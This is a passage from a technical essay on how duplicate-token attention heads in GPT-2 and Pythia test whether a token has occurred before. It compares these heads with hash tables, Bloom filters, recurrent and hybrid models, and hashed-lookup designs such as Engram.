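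The successful model also has a length limit. Its four heads rotate with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, so the combination repeats every 5,005 positions. Accuracy on random strings stayed near 98% for lengths between 2,000 and 5,000 letters, well beyond the training range, but fell to 0.35% at 5,008 letters.

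## Why does next-token training produce such heads?

Training adjusts a model's weights only to make the actual next token more probable, with no explicit reward for detecting repeats. Detecting them may still help prediction, because words recur in bursts. Attention may also make matching so easy to learn that a small benefit is enough for such heads to form. Duplicate-token heads could be a step towards induction heads, or they could serve mainly to enrich the current token's embedding and respond to repeats as a side effect. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they differ in which training data should produce the heads and when the heads should appear.

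### Words recur in bursts

A word is much more likely to occur in a document if it has already occurred there. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this in Associated Press news stories by splitting each story in half. The word "hostages" appeared in the first half of 1,143 stories from 1990, and 638 of those (56%) also had it in the second half. Of the other 77,344 stories, only 0.7% had it in the second half.

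The table gives the chance that a word appears in the second half of a 1990 story.

| Word | All stories | Word in first half | Word not in first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 0.26% |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 0.72% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 0.91% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 5.9% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |

The size of the effect depends much more on the kind of word than on its frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but an earlier mention makes "Kennedy" 22 times more likely and "except" only three times more likely. If occurrences were independent, a name with probability p of appearing once would appear twice with probability p². Church found that "Noriega" appeared twice with probability of about 0.75p.

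The benefit in training can be measured by the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Church's figures are chances of appearing anywhere in half a story, so they do not convert directly into next-token probabilities. As an invented example, suppose "Noriega" is a single token with a usual probability of 0.00001 at each position, and one mention raises its true probability 90-fold, to 0.0009. If the model makes the same adjustment, its loss falls from 11.5 to 7.0 each time the name recurs. At every other position, its loss rises by about 0.0009, because the other tokens share slightly less probability. Over 1,000 tokens the name recurs about 0.9 times, so the adjustment lowers the total loss by about 4.1 where the name recurs and raises it by about 0.9 elsewhere, a net reduction of about 3.2.

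If the average loss is 3 per token, the saving on that one name is about 0.1% of the total loss, and a document contains many such words. A threefold rise in probability, as for "except", would save only 1.1 per occurrence.

A model can get some of this gain without detecting a repeat. Church found that words missing from the first half of a story but common in similar stories also became more likely to appear in the second half, though the increase was smaller than for words that had already occurred. A model could therefore predict "Noriega" partly from "Panama".

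### The current token and the next one

Burstiness is a good reason to check whether likely next words have already occurred. Speech recognition systems did this before transformers, using what Church calls cache models, which keep a list of recent words and use it to adjust the probability of each candidate. But a duplicate-token head checks whether the current token has already occurred.

Suppose a story mentions "General Noriega" twice. When the model has to predict the second "Noriega", the current token is "General", so a duplicate-token head can only detect that "General" has occurred before. The head detects the repeated name at the next position, after the model has made its prediction. An induction head is more directly useful here, since it can attend from the second "General" to the first "Noriega" and raise the name's probability.

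A duplicate-token head can therefore reduce the loss only on later tokens, and only through other components. In the name task, the benefit comes four words after the repeat and depends on the S-inhibition and name mover heads.

This makes the head harder to learn. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the change would affect the loss if the rest of the model stayed the same. A better repeat signal does not reduce the loss if no later component uses it, and later components cannot learn to use a signal that does not exist. Randomly initialised weights probably provide a faint signal and some slight use of it, so training can still start. But the gradient should be weaker at first than for a head that improves predictions directly. Burstiness explains why tracking repeats is useful, but not why the model uses this kind of head to do it.

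### How gradient descent learns to match

Attention can learn to match identical vectors from very simple examples. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task in which the tokens are random vectors instead of words. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector at an unknown position, and the model has to output the vector that came after it. Every sequence uses new random vectors, so there are no word associations to memorise.

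The simplest version uses exact copies and trains only the combined query and key matrix, W. The previous-token step and the value weights are fixed. Let q be the last vector, m the earlier vector that matches it and x any other vector. The match should score higher than the mismatch, so training has to increase the gap

m W qᵀ − x W qᵀ

The change to W that increases this gap fastest is mᵀq − xᵀq. Since q is a copy of m, this equals mᵀm − xᵀm. Averaged over many sequences, the xᵀm terms cancel out because x and m are unrelated, while the mᵀm terms add up to a multiple of the identity matrix. (The actual loss weights these terms unevenly, but random vectors have no preferred direction, so the average first step from W = 0 is still a multiple of the identity.)

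W works as an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors as a sum of products. Each example adds the pair "m matches m", and together the examples amount to a general rule that every vector matches itself. If something similar happens in language models, the rule would cover the whole embedding space, including rare tokens, which would explain why duplicate-token heads respond to random tokens as well as to words that often repeat.

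Gonon and colleagues also prove that if the loss goes to zero and some technical conditions hold, W keeps growing later in training, and its direction approaches the one that separates matches from mismatches by the widest margin. The softmax then puts nearly all its attention on the match. In some of their experiments W came to point in this direction, but in others the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 before training ended.

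The learned match also transfers to other data. A model trained on random vectors learned to classify handwritten characters with its attention layers frozen and only its input and output embeddings retrained. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. This suggests that the match is not tied to the original vectors, although the new embeddings could have adapted to what the frozen heads required.

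Attention seems to matter for this task. Four types of network without attention, each about the same size, still had clearly higher loss after 30 times as many training steps.

These results make it plausible that training can easily produce an identity-like matrix in GPT-2, but they do not show that it did. Real embeddings are not evenly spread, and some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. The matrix W in this experiment also belongs to an induction head. Each head has its own weights, so L0H5 does not gain the ability to match tokens when an induction head in layer 5 learns it. Ease of learning also cannot be the whole explanation, because an untrained model has no duplicate-token heads, so what these heads write must also help reduce the training loss.

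### Is it a step towards induction?

The standard induction circuit pairs an induction head with a previous-token head. It doesn't include a duplicate-token head, although induction heads could plausibly use one because they also depend on an earlier copy of the current token.

Gonon and colleagues saw this circuit form in complete transformers trained on their task. In a two-layer model, the loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and then levelled off. During the drop, the first layer became a previous-token layer and the second an induction layer, and their scores rose from chance to nearly 1. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 32 layers. A duplicate-token head would have helped little with this task directly, because it would retrieve a copy of a vector the model already has, which doesn't indicate the vector that follows.

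#### When induction heads form

Induction heads also form abruptly in language models, at a point that is fairly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If B is the number of sequences in each training update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads start to form after about

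574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by 23%, but the model still needs 55% more tokens in total because each update uses twice as many. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

The training data determine whether the heads form at all. In one experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but did not make them form earlier. When the share was 30%, no induction heads formed.

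They then separated two properties of repeated pairs. After the pattern A B … A, frequency is how often a second A of this kind occurs, as a share of all tokens, and reliability is how often B follows it. The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, induction heads formed. With the figures reversed they did not, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. The boundary was roughly

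reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

so a frequency of 10% requires a reliability of about 37%, and a frequency of 1% requires about 89%.

Tokenization helps natural text meet this condition. If a tokenizer splits "Noriega" into "Nor" and "iega", each new mention of the name repeats the pair, and "iega" follows "Nor" very reliably. When a text uses such a word in a burst, the pair recurs, and induction directly lowers the training loss by predicting its second token.

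Repetition alone was not enough, however. In models trained on text where each token was independent of the one before, no head showed the attention pattern of an induction head, even when repeated pairs were added at the highest rates. Some of these models did show partial induction-like behaviour on other measures.

#### A possible companion

These experiments suggest a way to test whether duplicate-token heads can form without induction heads. A duplicate-token head matches A with A whatever comes next, so it could form on text with frequent but unreliable repeats, where induction heads do not. Aoyama and colleagues measured only induction, but calculating duplicate scores for the same 60 models would provide this test. If duplicate-token heads appeared in models without induction heads, that would show that they do not merely accompany induction heads.

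Duplicate-token heads could still contribute to induction by another route. If one of them wrote the position of the earlier copy, a later head could attend to the next position and find the token that followed. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* suggests that the positional information from these heads might help with induction, but does not test whether later layers use it for that.

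In GPT-2 small, Balogh found the membership-testing heads in layers 0 and 1, previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6, and induction heads in layers 5 to 11. Most of the induction heads come after both other kinds, so layer order alone does not show which kind they rely on.

### A by-product of enriching the embedding

Another possibility is that training never rewarded these heads for detecting repeats. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* concludes that L0H1 and L0H5 effectively act as a token embedding, because they mostly write the current token's identity. A third head in the same layer, L0H10, puts about a quarter of its attention on repeated tokens.

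Suppose the model benefits when a head in the first layer adds some useful function of the current token, perhaps a correction that makes its embedding easier for later layers to read. The head then has to avoid mixing in other tokens. It can do this by attending only to the current position and any earlier copies of the same token. Attending to the copies does little harm, because their value vectors contain the same token information. An attention score that depends only on the current and attended tokens would also be the same for the copies as for the current position. The head would look like a repeat detector even though its purpose was to add information about the current token.

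This would also explain why mean-ablating Balogh's four candidate heads worsened predictions even on sentences without repeats.

One objection is that the first MLP also reads the current token and can compute more complicated functions of it, so it is unclear why the model would need attention heads for this. GPT-2 could also keep a head on the current token by matching position vectors, without attending to earlier copies. Finally, later heads use the position of the earlier copy in the name task, so in the finished model the response to repeats is not just an unused side effect. It could have started as one before later heads learned to use it.

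Pythia may offer a cleaner test because it does not add position vectors to its embeddings, so a first-layer head that divided its attention between the current token and its copies could not signal a repeat. If Pythia has such first-layer heads, they must have formed for another reason. Balogh found that three of the four candidate heads in Pythia-160M are in the first third of the model, but does not specify their layers or how much attention they give to the current position.

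Researchers could also test this in GPT-2 by forcing L0H5 to attend only to the current position, which would preserve the embedding but remove the information about earlier copies. If predictions barely changed even on text with many repeats, the head would be useful mostly for enriching the embedding. If they got worse mainly after repeats, the model would also be using the head to detect repeats.

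### When the heads appear during training

The order in which components form could help decide between these explanations. If duplicate-token heads appear before any later heads that use a repeat signal, they probably formed for some other reason, but if they appear together with those heads, a direct benefit from detecting repeats is more likely.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia models, each of which has 154 public checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Copy suppression heads appeared at around the same time as the name movers. The researchers also tracked heads that continue sequences such as days of the week, but they give no curve over training for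 duplicate-token heads. They calculated duplicate scores only to identify the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, and they report the contribution of duplicate-token heads together with that of induction heads.

For Pythia's settings, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form after about 0.8 billion tokens. This conflicts less with the figure of 2 billion than it seems to, because the formula predicts the start of the rise, and Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

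Most Pythia models learned the tasks and formed the relevant heads after similar amounts of training, despite large differences in size. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn abilities in order of how often they are useful, which would give the Pythia models similar schedules because they all train on the same data. If so, the frequency of useful repeats in the text should influence when duplicate-token heads form, provided that training rewards repeat detection itself. The public checkpoints would allow a direct test, since measuring the duplicate score requires only random sequences repeated twice.

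#### A name circuit without duplicate-token heads

In Pythia-160M, the circuit for the name task contains no duplicate-token heads, although the circuits in larger Pythia models do. Yet Balogh found four heads in Pythia-160M that attend selectively to repeated tokens. The model therefore seems to have such heads without relying on them for the name task, through which they became known.

Other explanations could reconcile the two results. Tigges and colleagues included only heads with a measurable effect on the task, so they could have missed a small contribution. Some of Balogh's four heads could also be like L3H0, since he reports no control for Pythia.

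Pythia-160M can also handle a repeated name by other means. Its S-inhibition heads receive information from induction heads. Its copy suppression heads improve performance on the task, whereas those in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often.

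Individual heads can also change function during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads continued to perform the task. The circuit's overall method stayed the same. Most of what is known about duplicate-token heads comes from fully trained models, and a head's function at the end of training may differ from the one it first learned.

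### Is membership testing a "fundamental computational primitive"?

Balogh argues that membership testing is a "fundamental computational primitive" for language processing because models learn it without being explicitly trained to do it. The evidence comes from four models in two families. The three GPT-2 models share their training data, tokenizer and basic design, so they are closer to one case at three sizes than to three independent cases. Pythia is a more useful comparison because it encodes position differently and comes from another developer, but it is also a small transformer with softmax attention.

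The same heads could recur across models because language rewards membership testing, or because this kind of network tends to produce them as a by-product. To tell these explanations apart, it would be more informative to study models trained on text without bursts of repeated tokens, or networks that do not compare tokens by dot product, than to add more models of the same design, which would only show that the pattern is common.

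A fundamental operation should also be widely used and hard to replace. There is some evidence of wide use, since GPT-2 relies on duplicate-token heads both to avoid predicting a repeated name and to find the colour of a repeated object. But Pythia-160M does the name task without them, which suggests they can be replaced. The damage from ablating these heads doesn't measure the importance of membership testing either, because the heads also supply other information. The results support calling membership testing a recurring behaviour of small transformers, but not a fundamental operation.

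Balogh also proposes building a membership test into future models, so that they don't have to learn one and can use their attention heads for other work. This would be a good experiment even if it saved no computation. Each token could come with a label showing whether it has occurred before, and perhaps how far back. The label should reduce the number of duplicate-token heads if models form them because they need that information, but not if the heads mainly enrich the embedding.

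## How do attention heads compare with hash tables, Bloom filters and fixed-memory networks?

Programmers usually test membership with a hash table, which stores the items themselves, or a Bloom filter, which stores only a compressed record of them. An attention head uses a more basic method, keeping an entry for every token and comparing each new token with all the entries. Recurrent networks are closer to the Bloom filter because they must fit their entire input into a fixed-size memory.

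### Hash tables and Bloom filters

A hash table has numbered slots and a hash function, which turns an item into a slot number that looks random but is always the same for that item. To insert "doctor", a program computes its slot number, say 417, and stores the word there. To look for "doctor" later, it computes 417 again and checks that slot. Two words can have the same slot number, so the program compares the stored word with the one it wants and tries another slot if they differ. The answer is always correct, and a lookup takes about as long with a million items as with a hundred if the table has enough free slots. A slot can also hold extra information, such as the word's last position.

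A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, represents a set of items without storing the items themselves. It has m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions that each turn an item into a number from 1 to m. Inserting an item sets the k bits at those positions to 1, and a query checks the same k bits. If any of them is 0, the item isn't in the set, so a "no" is always correct. If all of them are 1, the filter returns "yes", which can be a false positive because other items may together have set those bits.

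The false positive rate follows from how full the filter is. Inserting n items sets a randomly chosen bit kn times, and each time a given bit has a 1/m chance of being the one. It is therefore still 0 at the end with probability

(1 − 1/m)^(kn) ≈ e^(−kn/m)

A new item causes a false positive if all k of its bits are 1. Treating the bits as independent, this has probability

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

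Extra hash functions give a query more bits to check, but they also fill the filter faster. The best compromise is k = (m/n) ln 2, which leaves half the bits at 1. The false positive rate is then 2^(−k), and the filter needs

m = n log₂(1/p) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 n log₂(1/p)

bits. No other design can do much better on arbitrary sets. Suppose there are U possible items, where U is very large. A tester with no false negatives and a false positive rate of p returns yes for about pU of them. One state of its memory can therefore represent only sets drawn from those pU items, which make up about pⁿ of all sets of size n. To cover every set, the memory needs at least (1/p)ⁿ different states, or n log₂(1/p) bits.

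For 180 items and a false positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs about 1,725 bits and 7 hash functions, while the lower bound is about 1,196 bits.

A Bloom filter saves little memory when the items are single tokens. GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so a plain list of 180 token numbers at 16 bits each takes 2,880 bits. There are about 2^1717 ways to choose 180 different tokens from this vocabulary, so an ideal code could store the exact set in about 1,717 bits, slightly fewer than the Bloom filter uses to store it with some errors. A bitmap with one bit per token in the vocabulary is even simpler. It takes about 6 kilobytes and never makes a mistake, however long the context. Bloom filters are more useful when there are far more possible items, as with web addresses.

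### An attention head scans a list

An attention head stores a key for every position in the context. In GPT-2 small, each key has 64 numbers, so 180 keys at 16 bits per number take 184,320 bits, about 107 times as much as the Bloom filter. The values take the same amount of memory as the keys. A repeated token adds a new key even though it is already in the set. After 500 copies of one word, the head has stored 500 keys, whereas a Bloom filter does not change after the first copy.

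Balogh's comparison of attention heads with a 64-bit Bloom filter understates how much the heads store. He chose 64 bits because each head has 64 dimensions, but that is the length of a single key. With 180 keys, a head has 2,880 times as many bits as the filter. The filter would have a false positive rate of at least 94% with 180 items. Balogh found very low rates in two heads and concludes that they exceed the capacity of a classical filter, but with that many more bits, a head does not require an unusual storage mechanism to achieve such rates.

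| | Hash table | Bloom filter | Attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Grows with the number of different items | Fixed in advance, about 9.6 bits per item for 1% false positives | Grows with every token, including repeats |
| Time per query | About constant | k bit checks | One comparison per stored key |
| Errors | None | False positives only | False positives and false negatives |
| Effect of similarity | None | None | Similar tokens tend to score higher |
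| Result | The item and any information stored with it | Yes or no | A weighted average of the values, mostly from the best matches |

The methods make different errors because they compare items differently. After storing "doctor", a Bloom filter with ordinary hash functions is no more likely to give a false positive for "physician" than for "giraffe". An attention head scores tokens with dot products, so tokens with similar vectors can partly match. The head also doesn't produce a yes-or-no answer, and any threshold for counting its attention as a match can be too low for some tokens and too high for others.

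A query at GPT-2's last position requires 1,024 comparisons of 64 numbers each, or 65,536 multiplications, whereas the Bloom filter checks seven bits. Graphics chips do the multiplications in parallel, which makes the scan practical for short contexts. The head also provides much more than a yes or no, because its attention weights point to the earlier copy and its output contains information from that position, which the name task depends on.

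This is also why the list is hard to compress. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) proves a lower bound on the memory that any algorithm needs to approximate attention while generating text. This bound implies that large savings are possible only if the embedding dimension grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of tokens. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (2026) describes earlier results in which memory grows more slowly than the context, with the amount needed depending on how much error the user accepts. Both papers are about approximating a head's full output, which takes far more information than a membership test.

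### Replacing the scan with a hash table

A head can use a real hash table if it accepts only exact matches. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, designed such a head, called LEMA for short. It keeps only the sign of each number in a query or key, which turns both into strings of 64 plus and minus ones. Its output at position i is

o(i) = v(j), where j is the latest position before i with k(j) = q(i)

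o(i) = 0, if there is no such position

For each new token, the program looks up the query in a hash table and then inserts the key with its value. A later value overwrites an earlier one with the same key, so the table has one entry per distinct key. In a trained model with 834 million parameters, the average head's table had 1,700 entries after 16,000 tokens and 18,000 after 256,000.

This design would suit a duplicate-token head well. It excludes the current position and outputs exactly zero when nothing matches, so it needs no default token to attend to.

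Exact matching is hard to train because a small change to a weight usually doesn't flip any signs, so gradient descent can't tell which way to adjust the weight. Brösamle therefore starts with a smooth substitute and gradually sharpens it into exact matching. Training still compares all pairs of positions, so the method is more efficient only when the trained model is used.

In an artificial task, models read pairs of tokens and then had to give the partner of each token they saw again. LEMA models trained on only 8 pairs at a time remained almost perfect with 4,096 pairs. At language modelling, LEMA models are clearly worse than ordinary transformers. From 77 million parameters upwards, a LEMA model predicts text about as well as a transformer with 55–57% of its parameters. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never find a match, and training a small model on five times as much text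 worsened its recall of rare phrases. Brösamle partly blames the training method, so these results may understate what exact matching can do.

### Networks with a fixed memory

Recurrent networks don't keep a list of keys. They read one token at a time and update a state, a fixed set of numbers that has to carry everything they will later use. Modern versions include state-space models such as Mamba, and linear attention, which drops the softmax. In its simplest form, the state of linear attention is a matrix S, to which each token adds the product of its key and value:

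S(i) = S(i−1) + k(i)ᵀ v(i)

Multiplying the query by this matrix gives

q(i) S(i) = Σⱼ (q(i) · k(j)) v(j)

This is a weighted sum of the earlier values, as in ordinary attention, but the network doesn't have to store those values separately. If the keys are at right angles, a query retrieves exactly the matching key's value. A fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of such keys. Beyond that limit, each query also picks up traces of other values.

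#### How much memory the task requires

A communication argument gives the minimum size of a fixed-memory network's state. Alice runs the network on the first part of a text and sends Bob the resulting state, which is his only information about her text. If the network tests membership perfectly, Bob can copy the state and run the network from each copy on a different token in the vocabulary. This tells him exactly which tokens Alice's text contains, so two texts with different sets of tokens must produce different states.

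Recording exactly which 180 different GPT-2 tokens have appeared requires at least 1,717 bits, or 54 numbers of 32 bits, which is a tiny state by modern standards. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, study a setting where the vocabulary grows with the input. One of their tasks is to decide whether a token occurs more than t times, which is a membership test when t = 0. They prove that a recurrent network fails on long enough inputs if its memory grows more slowly than the input, even if it can write out intermediate steps, whereas a transformer of constant size can succeed. With GPT-2's fixed vocabulary, however, a recurrent state containing one bit for each of the 50,257 tokens would be enough for a text of any length.

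The memory needed for other tasks has no such limit. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* proves that a recurrent network that has to output the token at a given position in an N-token input needs a state of at least N/p numbers, where p is the number of bits in each. At 16 bits, a million tokens would require 62,500 numbers. Sanford and colleagues show that a recurrent network's memory must also grow in proportion to the input if it has to average the items at a few specified positions. A fixed memory therefore limits a network much less in detecting whether a token has occurred than in recalling where it occurred or what was around it.

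#### Copying experiments

Copying a whole text is especially demanding because the state has to preserve every token in order. A vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L different strings of length L. A network whose memory can be in M different states when it starts to copy can produce at most M different outputs, so it copies a random string correctly with probability at most M/D^L. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this bound in *Repeat After Me* and note that real states can still hold a lot of text. For example, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough bits for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

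In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba models to learn to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually. Among pretrained language models, Pythia transformers were far better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a number in a phone book included in the context, although the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

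Jelassi and colleagues call their theoretical method for transformers "hash-based copying" because the model condenses the last few tokens into one vector and looks for an earlier match. The model still scans all the stored vectors, so it lacks the speed of a real hash table.

#### Room for more than they learn

Some of the gap between recurrent models and transformers comes from training rather than memory size. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on recalling pairs. Transformers did well across a wide range of learning rates, but recurrent models succeeded only within a very narrow range, which earlier comparisons had sometimes missed. With a better learning rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its hidden vectors.

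Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the capacity directly. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, simple linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state, regardless of the number of parameters. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected if the stored pairs interfere with one another. A single DeltaNet layer of the size used in a small language model recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs when trained only for this. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that can overwrite what it has stored under a key.

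This is still far from the theoretical limit, which *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives as the number of bits in the state divided by log₂ V, where V is the number of possible values. Each value in the recall task is one of 4,096 tokens, so it carries 12 bits. At 16 bits per number, 32 numbers take up 512 bits, more than 40 times the 12 bits in one value.

Ordinary language training leaves much of even this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on web text and tested them on copying a passage of 2,048 tokens, giving them the correct preceding tokens at each step. The transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did barely better than it did without seeing the passage. After extra training on copying, it reached 99.8% with a state of the same size, but its accuracy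 on new text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

The researchers suggest that ordinary text provides too little training signal for recall. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample completed a rare two-token phrase that had already occurred in the context. Repeating some sentences during training and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context closed the gap on distant phrases of this kind, but made general prediction slightly worse. Transformers evidently need less of this signal to learn to look back for repeats.

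#### The closer relative of a Bloom filter

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how Mamba stores key-value pairs. A learned linear map compresses each key into a shorter vector, so that identical keys still match strongly and different keys hardly match. The state is the sum of the products of each key and its value, as in linear attention. A query retrieves the value paired with its key, plus a little noise from every other pair. Because the noise terms partly cancel, the state size the model needs grows only in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also prove that it cannot grow more slowly.

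They describe the linear map as a hash function. Unlike the hash functions in a Bloom filter, it preserves similarity, and the recurrent state returns a value instead of a yes or no. But the recurrent state and a Bloom filter both store all their items in one fixed memory, and errors become more common as it fills. An attention head adds new storage for every token, so it is much less like a Bloom filter than the recurrent state is.

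### Two memories in one model

Many recent models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a few layers of softmax attention. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), these hybrids often match or outperform models that use only attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes the attention layers as a way to restore the recall that recurrent layers lack. Wen and colleagues prove that, for models that can write out intermediate steps, adding one transformer layer to a recurrent network is enough to close its theoretical gap with transformers.

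Hybrid models let us compare both kinds of memory within the same model. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and erased either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state. They then asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. "Sleep" is closely related to the listed words but was not one of them. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered yes.

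| Model | Related word, recurrent state only | Related word, attention only | Unrelated word, recurrent state only | Unrelated word, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 29% | 1% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 32% | 0% | 11% |

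With both memories intact, none of the models made this mistake. The two memories differ clearly in Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, where the recurrent state preserves roughly what the list was about and the attention memory can distinguish the exact words. The results for the other three models are less clear. Falcon-H1-7B answers yes for more than half of all absent words when it has only its attention memory, and Qwen3.5-27B does no better on related words with one memory than with the other.

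Qwen3.5-4B also produces false negatives when it has only its attention memory. It recognised 71% of the words in the list, compared with 98% when it had only its recurrent state. Erasing half of a model's memory creates a situation that never occurred in training, so the erasure itself may cause some of these errors.

In a second test, the model's errors closely resembled those of a Bloom filter. The list contained words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question was about a combination of their parts, "sunlight". Using only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 32% of such combinations. When the list contained only one of the two parts, the figure was 18% or 5%, depending on which part. A Bloom filter makes the same kind of mistake when several inserted items together set all the bits of an item that was never inserted. The resemblance is only partial because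 word parts, unlike hash bits, have meanings.

### Filters that learn or respond to similarity

The lower bound of n log₂(1/p) bits applies to arbitrary sets. A filter can use less memory when the items in a set have something in common. Tim Kraska and colleagues used this in 2018 to design the learned Bloom filter, one of several purpose-built structures that Balogh compares with his attention heads. A trained classifier first predicts whether an item is a member. A small ordinary Bloom filter stores the members that the classifier misses, so there are still no false negatives.

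For example, an ordinary filter for a million harmful web addresses needs about 9.6 million bits for a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a classifier recognises half of the addresses and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. A backup filter for the other half, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, needs 5.5 million bits. The total false positive rate is again about 1%, so the design saves memory if the classifier takes less than about 4.1 million bits. Michael Mitzenmacher later proposed "sandwiching" the classifier between two Bloom filters, so that the first filter rejects many non-members before they reach the classifier.

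The neural Bloom filter, which Jack Rae and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a network that learns from many related sets how to store a new one. This is closer to how a language model works, since the model's weights stay the same while the stored context changes with every text. But Rae and colleagues trained their network to test membership, whereas language models are not explicitly trained to do so.

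Other filters deliberately respond to similar items. Locality-sensitive hashing uses hash functions that tend to give similar items the same result. One such function records which side of a random plane each vector is on. LEMA's signs work like this, except that training chooses the planes. A distance-sensitive Bloom filter, which Adam Kirsch and Mitzenmacher defined in 2006, uses such functions to check whether an item is close to any member of the set. It should return yes for items within one distance of a member and no for items beyond a second, larger distance from all members. For items in between, either answer is acceptable. Two close items can still get different hash values, so false negatives are possible too. Balogh thinks this filter best describes the heads he studied, because they also respond to some similar tokens. Unlike such a filter, though, a head keeps a separate key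 for every token.

### Hashed lookup in new language models

Balogh's proposal to build a hash-based membership module into language models has some indirect support from models released in 2026. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented design, Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, Engram applies several hash functions to the last few tokens. Each function gives an address in a large table, where the model looks up a learned vector. Two phrases may share one address but are unlikely to share all of them, and Bloom filters use several hash functions for the same reason. A gate then reduces the influence of the retrieved vectors if they don't fit the context.

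Compared with a model that also had 27 billion parameters and used the same computation per token, Engram scored 3.4 points higher on a knowledge test and 5.0 points higher on a reasoning test. On a task that requires finding several facts in a long text, it raised the score from 84.2 to 97.0. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table handles common local phrases, which frees attention for the rest of the context. Balogh hopes for a similar benefit from a membership module.

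But Engram's table contains what the model learned in training, and a phrase retrieves the same vectors whether it is new to the text or has already occurred ten times. Engram therefore doesn't test membership in the context. *NGM* (2026) lists several related designs, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also retrieves learned vectors for short phrases by hashing. LEMA does keep a record of the context, but it replaces all the attention heads and makes prediction worse.

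Parts of Engram would still be useful in a membership module. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points out that such designs compute addresses from the input tokens, so they don't have to scan the table. A program could likewise mark every repeated token before the model runs. Engram also ignores capital letters and preceding spaces when it compares tokens, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. With this step, a membership test would count "the" as a repeat of "The", even though GPT-2 assigns them different tokens.

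For single tokens, a 6-kilobyte bitmap would give the module exact answers without a Bloom filter or any other hashing. A table of about 63 kilobytes could record the last position of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is what the name task mainly uses. Bloom filters become worthwhile for phrases. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so a bitmap would take 316 megabytes for each text. A Bloom filter for the 1,023 two-token phrases in a full context would need about 1.2 kilobytes at a false positive rate of 1%.

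## Does any head fill up like a Bloom filter?

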